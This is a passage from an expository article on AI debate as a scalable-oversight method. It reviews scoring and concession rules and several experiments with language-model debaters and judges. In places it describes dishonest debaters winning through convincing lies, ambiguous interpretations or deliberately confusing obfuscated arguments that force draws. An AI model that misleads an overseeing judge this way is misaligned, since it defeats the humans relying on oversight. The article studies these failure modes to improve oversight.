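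Vojtěch Kovařík had earlier argued that debate should stay zero-sum. He imagined a debater who notices a fatal flaw in its opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose this means that the debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when the judge isn't confused. If confusion counts as a draw worth zero, pointing out the flaw raises the debater's average score from 0 to 0.09. If confusion counts as a loss for both debaters, its average falls to −0.01, so it will keep quiet about the flaw. Demski accepted that a similar problem could affect his own game when debaters don't trust each other to be honest.

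Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments. An honest debater gains one point by exposing a lie but loses two if its opponent answers with another convincing lie. If the chance of that is above 50%, the honest debater does better by conceding at once, which leaves the original lie unchallenged. Demski agreed that this was "really bad" and that keeping the chance below 50% in every case was a demanding requirement.

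Shah also doubted that the new payoffs were necessary. If honest arguments eventually leave a liar with no convincing reply, the honest debater gets the last word in a long enough debate, and ordinary zero-sum scoring already favours honesty. Demski had worried that a losing debater would keep arguing in the hope of getting the last word. Shah replied that it might try but wouldn't necessarily win. If instead every argument has a convincing reply, nothing in the game distinguishes true statements from false ones, and no scoring rule can make honesty the only stable strategy.

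Demski then added a note to the post calling this part of his analysis "pretty weird" and admitting that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. He did not withdraw the idea that debate could protect a judge from bad arguments as long as somebody can explain what is wrong with them. He also still thought that convincing lies, even if they always exist, might be harder to find during training than honest refutations. If so, penalizing concessions less could conceivably help training, but neither he nor Shah showed that it would.

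It would be hard to tell from the transcripts whether such training had worked. When both debaters are honest, the second concedes immediately because it has nothing to object to, but a debater avoiding the risk of losing two points does the same. Demski notes that debates this short would also give models little practice in refuting lies.

### Quitting without agreeing

People also give up arguments for different reasons, which *A Conversational War of Attrition* (Meyer-ter-Vehn, Smith and Bognar, 2017) models mathematically. Two jurors vote in turn until one accepts the other's verdict, and every extra round is a burden on both. Each has private evidence about the defendant. Both want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but one worries more about letting a guilty person go and the other about convicting an innocent one.

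A juror who holds out for a long time shows that they have strong evidence. An "ambivalent" opponent learns from this and agrees with the verdict by the time they give up. An "intransigent" opponent still believes the verdict is wrong but gives up because holding out any longer would be too great a burden. Jurors are ambivalent when they have little bias or when delay is very burdensome. When delay is only a small burden, they soon become intransigent.

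Holding out can also be misleading. Late in the debate, a patient juror with little bias may keep voting to convict even though they would acquit if they were deciding alone. Agreeing to acquit would end the discussion, whereas another round may reveal more of what the other juror knows, and the patient juror can still give way later.

An AI debater that is assigned a side and rewarded only for the outcome wants the same verdict whatever the evidence. Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues exclude jurors with that preference from their model, so the debater is more extreme than any juror in it. When the debater concedes, it is predicting how the judge will rule, so the judge learns little about the question that they wouldn't have concluded anyway.

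### Whether models know that they are losing

Even that prediction may be poor. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models debate six policy motions like those used in school debating championships. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech each model privately estimated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. They ran 60 debates in each of four settings.

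| Setting | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates ending with both above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies of one model, told they are equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with estimates shown to both | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Copies of one model, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |

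Only one side can win, so accurate estimates of each side's chance of winning would average 50%. The models started well above that in three of the four settings, and hearing the other side made them more confident in all four. A debater that thinks it has an 83.3% chance of winning won't concede even if conceding carries no penalty. To make conceding worthwhile, the rules would have to award it about 0.67 points, when a win is worth 1 point.

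These are averages, and some individual estimates were much lower. The motions had no correct answer, so no debater could discover that it was defending a false one. A model that knows its answer is wrong might judge its chances better. The researchers also did not train the models on their estimates. Under a concession rule, overconfident debaters would lose points by continuing to argue instead of conceding, and training might correct their overconfidence. When the models were told that the odds were even, their opening estimates fell to 50%, but they may only have been repeating the number.

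People can misjudge their chances of winning in either direction. Prasad and Nguyen compare their models with college debaters in an earlier study. The debaters put their chances at 65% on average, but their estimates varied far more than the models' did. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the people defending wrong answers may have given up too easily.

### Letting a debater choose its answer

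Letting a debater choose its side at the start avoids some of these problems, because the debater doesn't have to defend an answer it thinks is wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared two such arrangements in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In open consultancy, a single adviser argues for the answer it prefers. In open debate, one debater does the same and its opponent has to defend the other answer.

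Every debater was Google's Gemini Pro 1.5. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, though only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge questions with images. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. In some sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. In others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

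In open consultancy, judges were about as convinced when the adviser had picked the wrong answer as when it had picked the right one. Adding an opponent made judges much less likely to accept a wrong answer and somewhat less likely to accept a right one. Whether this raises overall accuracy depends on how often the adviser picks correctly.

| Questions | Chosen answer was right | Chosen answer was wrong | Gain on wrong choices needed to offset one point lost on right ones |
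|---|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | 88% | 12% | 7.3 points |
| Nothing hidden, text only | 84% | 16% | 5.3 points |
| With images | 71% | 29% | 2.4 points |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the second. It helps explain why open consultancy led to more accurate verdicts overall on the questions with a hidden article, even though its judges were worse at noticing wrong answers. On the other questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both arrangements, and weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

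Judges' ability to notice wrong answers matters more for training than the overall figure suggests. If judges believe an adviser equally often whether it is right or wrong, the agent score difference is close to zero and the adviser gains nothing by being right. Adding an opponent restores some of the incentive to be right. The comparison is imperfect because the questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 got wrong were probably harder than average for the judges too.

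The experiment doesn't show what the freedom to choose contributed, because no debater chose a side. Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from debates with assigned sides and picked out the debater whose assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. That debater's opponent had to disagree, and neither could concede. The difference between the two arrangements therefore measures the value of having an opponent. Kenton and colleagues also suggest an experiment in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same side.

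Their analysis of 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong is also relevant to concession. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. An honest debater that could foresee such an error would have a reason to concede, even though it was right and had argued well. The other 12 used questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to get models to repeat common misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting them in whichever way suited its answer.

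### A critic who may agree

Letting a critic agree could help the judge, because the critic's decision to object is then evidence that a solution is wrong. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct, and that a critic free to take either side objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. A solution it objects to has a 77% chance of being wrong, and one it accepts has about a 9% chance. If the critic has to object every time, the judge can't learn anything from the fact that it objected and must rely entirely on the quality of its arguments.

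*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a critic that can choose its side. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and declares whether it agrees. Neither may change position after that. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, adds competition mathematics.

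Each judge's score is its macro-F1, the average of its F1 for recognising correct solutions and its F1 for recognising wrong ones. This keeps a judge from doing well by accepting everything. A judge who accepted every puzzle solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution only | With proposer's defence | With critic's opening | Full debate |
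|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
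| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate scored higher than consultancy (the column with the proposer's defence) in seven of the eight rows, though only five of these gains were statistically significant. In mathematics, the proposer's defence made judges do worse than they did with the solution alone, so consultancy was a low baseline. With gpt-oss, debate mostly reversed this drop. The critic's opening statement clearly improved on the solution alone in only four rows, by 7 to 19 points.

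Later rebuttals added almost nothing. On the puzzles and code where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of questions. In mathematics, the weakest judge scored five points lower with rebuttals than without them. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairings that benefited on puzzles and code, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The gain seemed to depend on the critic being better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Among the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its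 own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

A critic that is allowed to agree with a solution can wrongly endorse it, leaving nobody to object. Most of the critics' mistakes were wrong endorsements. On code, the recall of the Qwen3.5-35B judge fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Problems that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were mostly accepting the critic's opinion without checking it.

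Julian Michael, who led the human debates described earlier, objected that a critic free to agree is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to an adversarial debater. Oversight has to work against a system that is trying to deceive the judge, but here nobody had to defend a wrong answer. He also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards judges who accept and reject in more balanced proportions. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting plain accuracy, which was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher than under consultancy in the five rows with significant gains, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

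They plan to use the format in training, with rewards that discourage lazy agreement. When proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing otherwise. If every gain and loss is one point and the judge is always right, a critic who thinks the solution is correct with probability q expects 1 − 2q from disagreeing and −(1 − q) from agreeing, so it should agree only if q is above two-thirds. Without the shared penalty, the threshold would be one-half. But applying the penalty requires finding out that both were wrong, which nobody can do on questions without an answer key.

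This work doesn't isolate the effect of allowing concessions either. It only compares having a critic with not having one, and longer debates with shorter ones. To measure that effect, the researchers would have to give the same critic the same solutions twice, once letting it agree and once making it object.

### Debates that end without a verdict

By 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University had proposed a form of debate in which the judge may leave the question undecided if neither side presents a complete and convincing case. They intended this mainly as a defence against obfuscated arguments. Under the OpenAI rules, an argument stands if the opponent can't find its flaw. A judge who may leave the question undecided doesn't have to let a long argument win when nobody can check it.

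The judge reaches fewer wrong verdicts this way, but also fewer verdicts overall. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates and their confidence is accurate. They are 95% sure in 40 debates, 80% sure in 30, 65% sure in 20, and only guessing in 10.

| Judge decides only if at least | Verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Share of verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% sure | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 65% sure | 90 | 15 | 17% |
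| 80% sure | 70 | 8 | 11% |
| 95% sure | 40 | 2 | 5% |

How confident the judge should be before deciding depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does. If a wrong verdict does w times as much harm as a right one does good, and leaving the question undecided does no harm or good, the judge should decide only when the probability of being right is above w/(1 + w). This threshold is 50% for w = 1. For w = 9 it is 90%, and the judge in the example would decide 40 questions out of 100.

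Letting judges leave questions undecided has no benefit if their confidence has little to do with their accuracy. Judges in Carro and colleagues' consultancies grew more confident without becoming more accurate, and judges like them might leave the wrong questions undecided.

The rule would also give dishonest debaters a reason to make debates too confusing to decide. If a draw is worth zero, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning can raise its expected score from −0.8 to 0 by forcing a draw. An obfuscated argument would be an obvious way to do this. If dishonest debaters can construct one for almost any question, the rule will prevent wrong verdicts only by leaving those questions unanswered.

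Counting a draw as a loss for both sides removes the reward for causing confusion. But a debater certain to lose is no worse off with a draw, and an honest debater may stop raising difficult objections, as in Kovařík's example. A compromise is to make a draw worth −0.5 to each side, which gives it the same threshold as a concession at c = 0.5. Any debater with less than a 25% chance of winning would prefer a draw to continuing the debate, but unlike a concession, the draw would deprive an honest opponent of a likely win.

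Some questions should be left undecided. One reader of the OpenAI team's report gave the example of whether viruses are alive, which depends on what "alive" means. The six ambiguous TruthfulQA questions may have been similar, and a judge allowed to decline to answer might have avoided those errors. The same reader pointed out that leaving a question undecided doesn't help someone who has to choose between two actions.

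The Anthropic team's first training experiments did not test the proposal, because they required the judge to pick one of two answers. A fair test must compare equal numbers of verdicts. If judges with the rule leave 30 debates in 100 undecided, the experimenter should also discard the 30 least confident verdicts from the judges without it, then see which group made fewer mistakes in its remaining 70.
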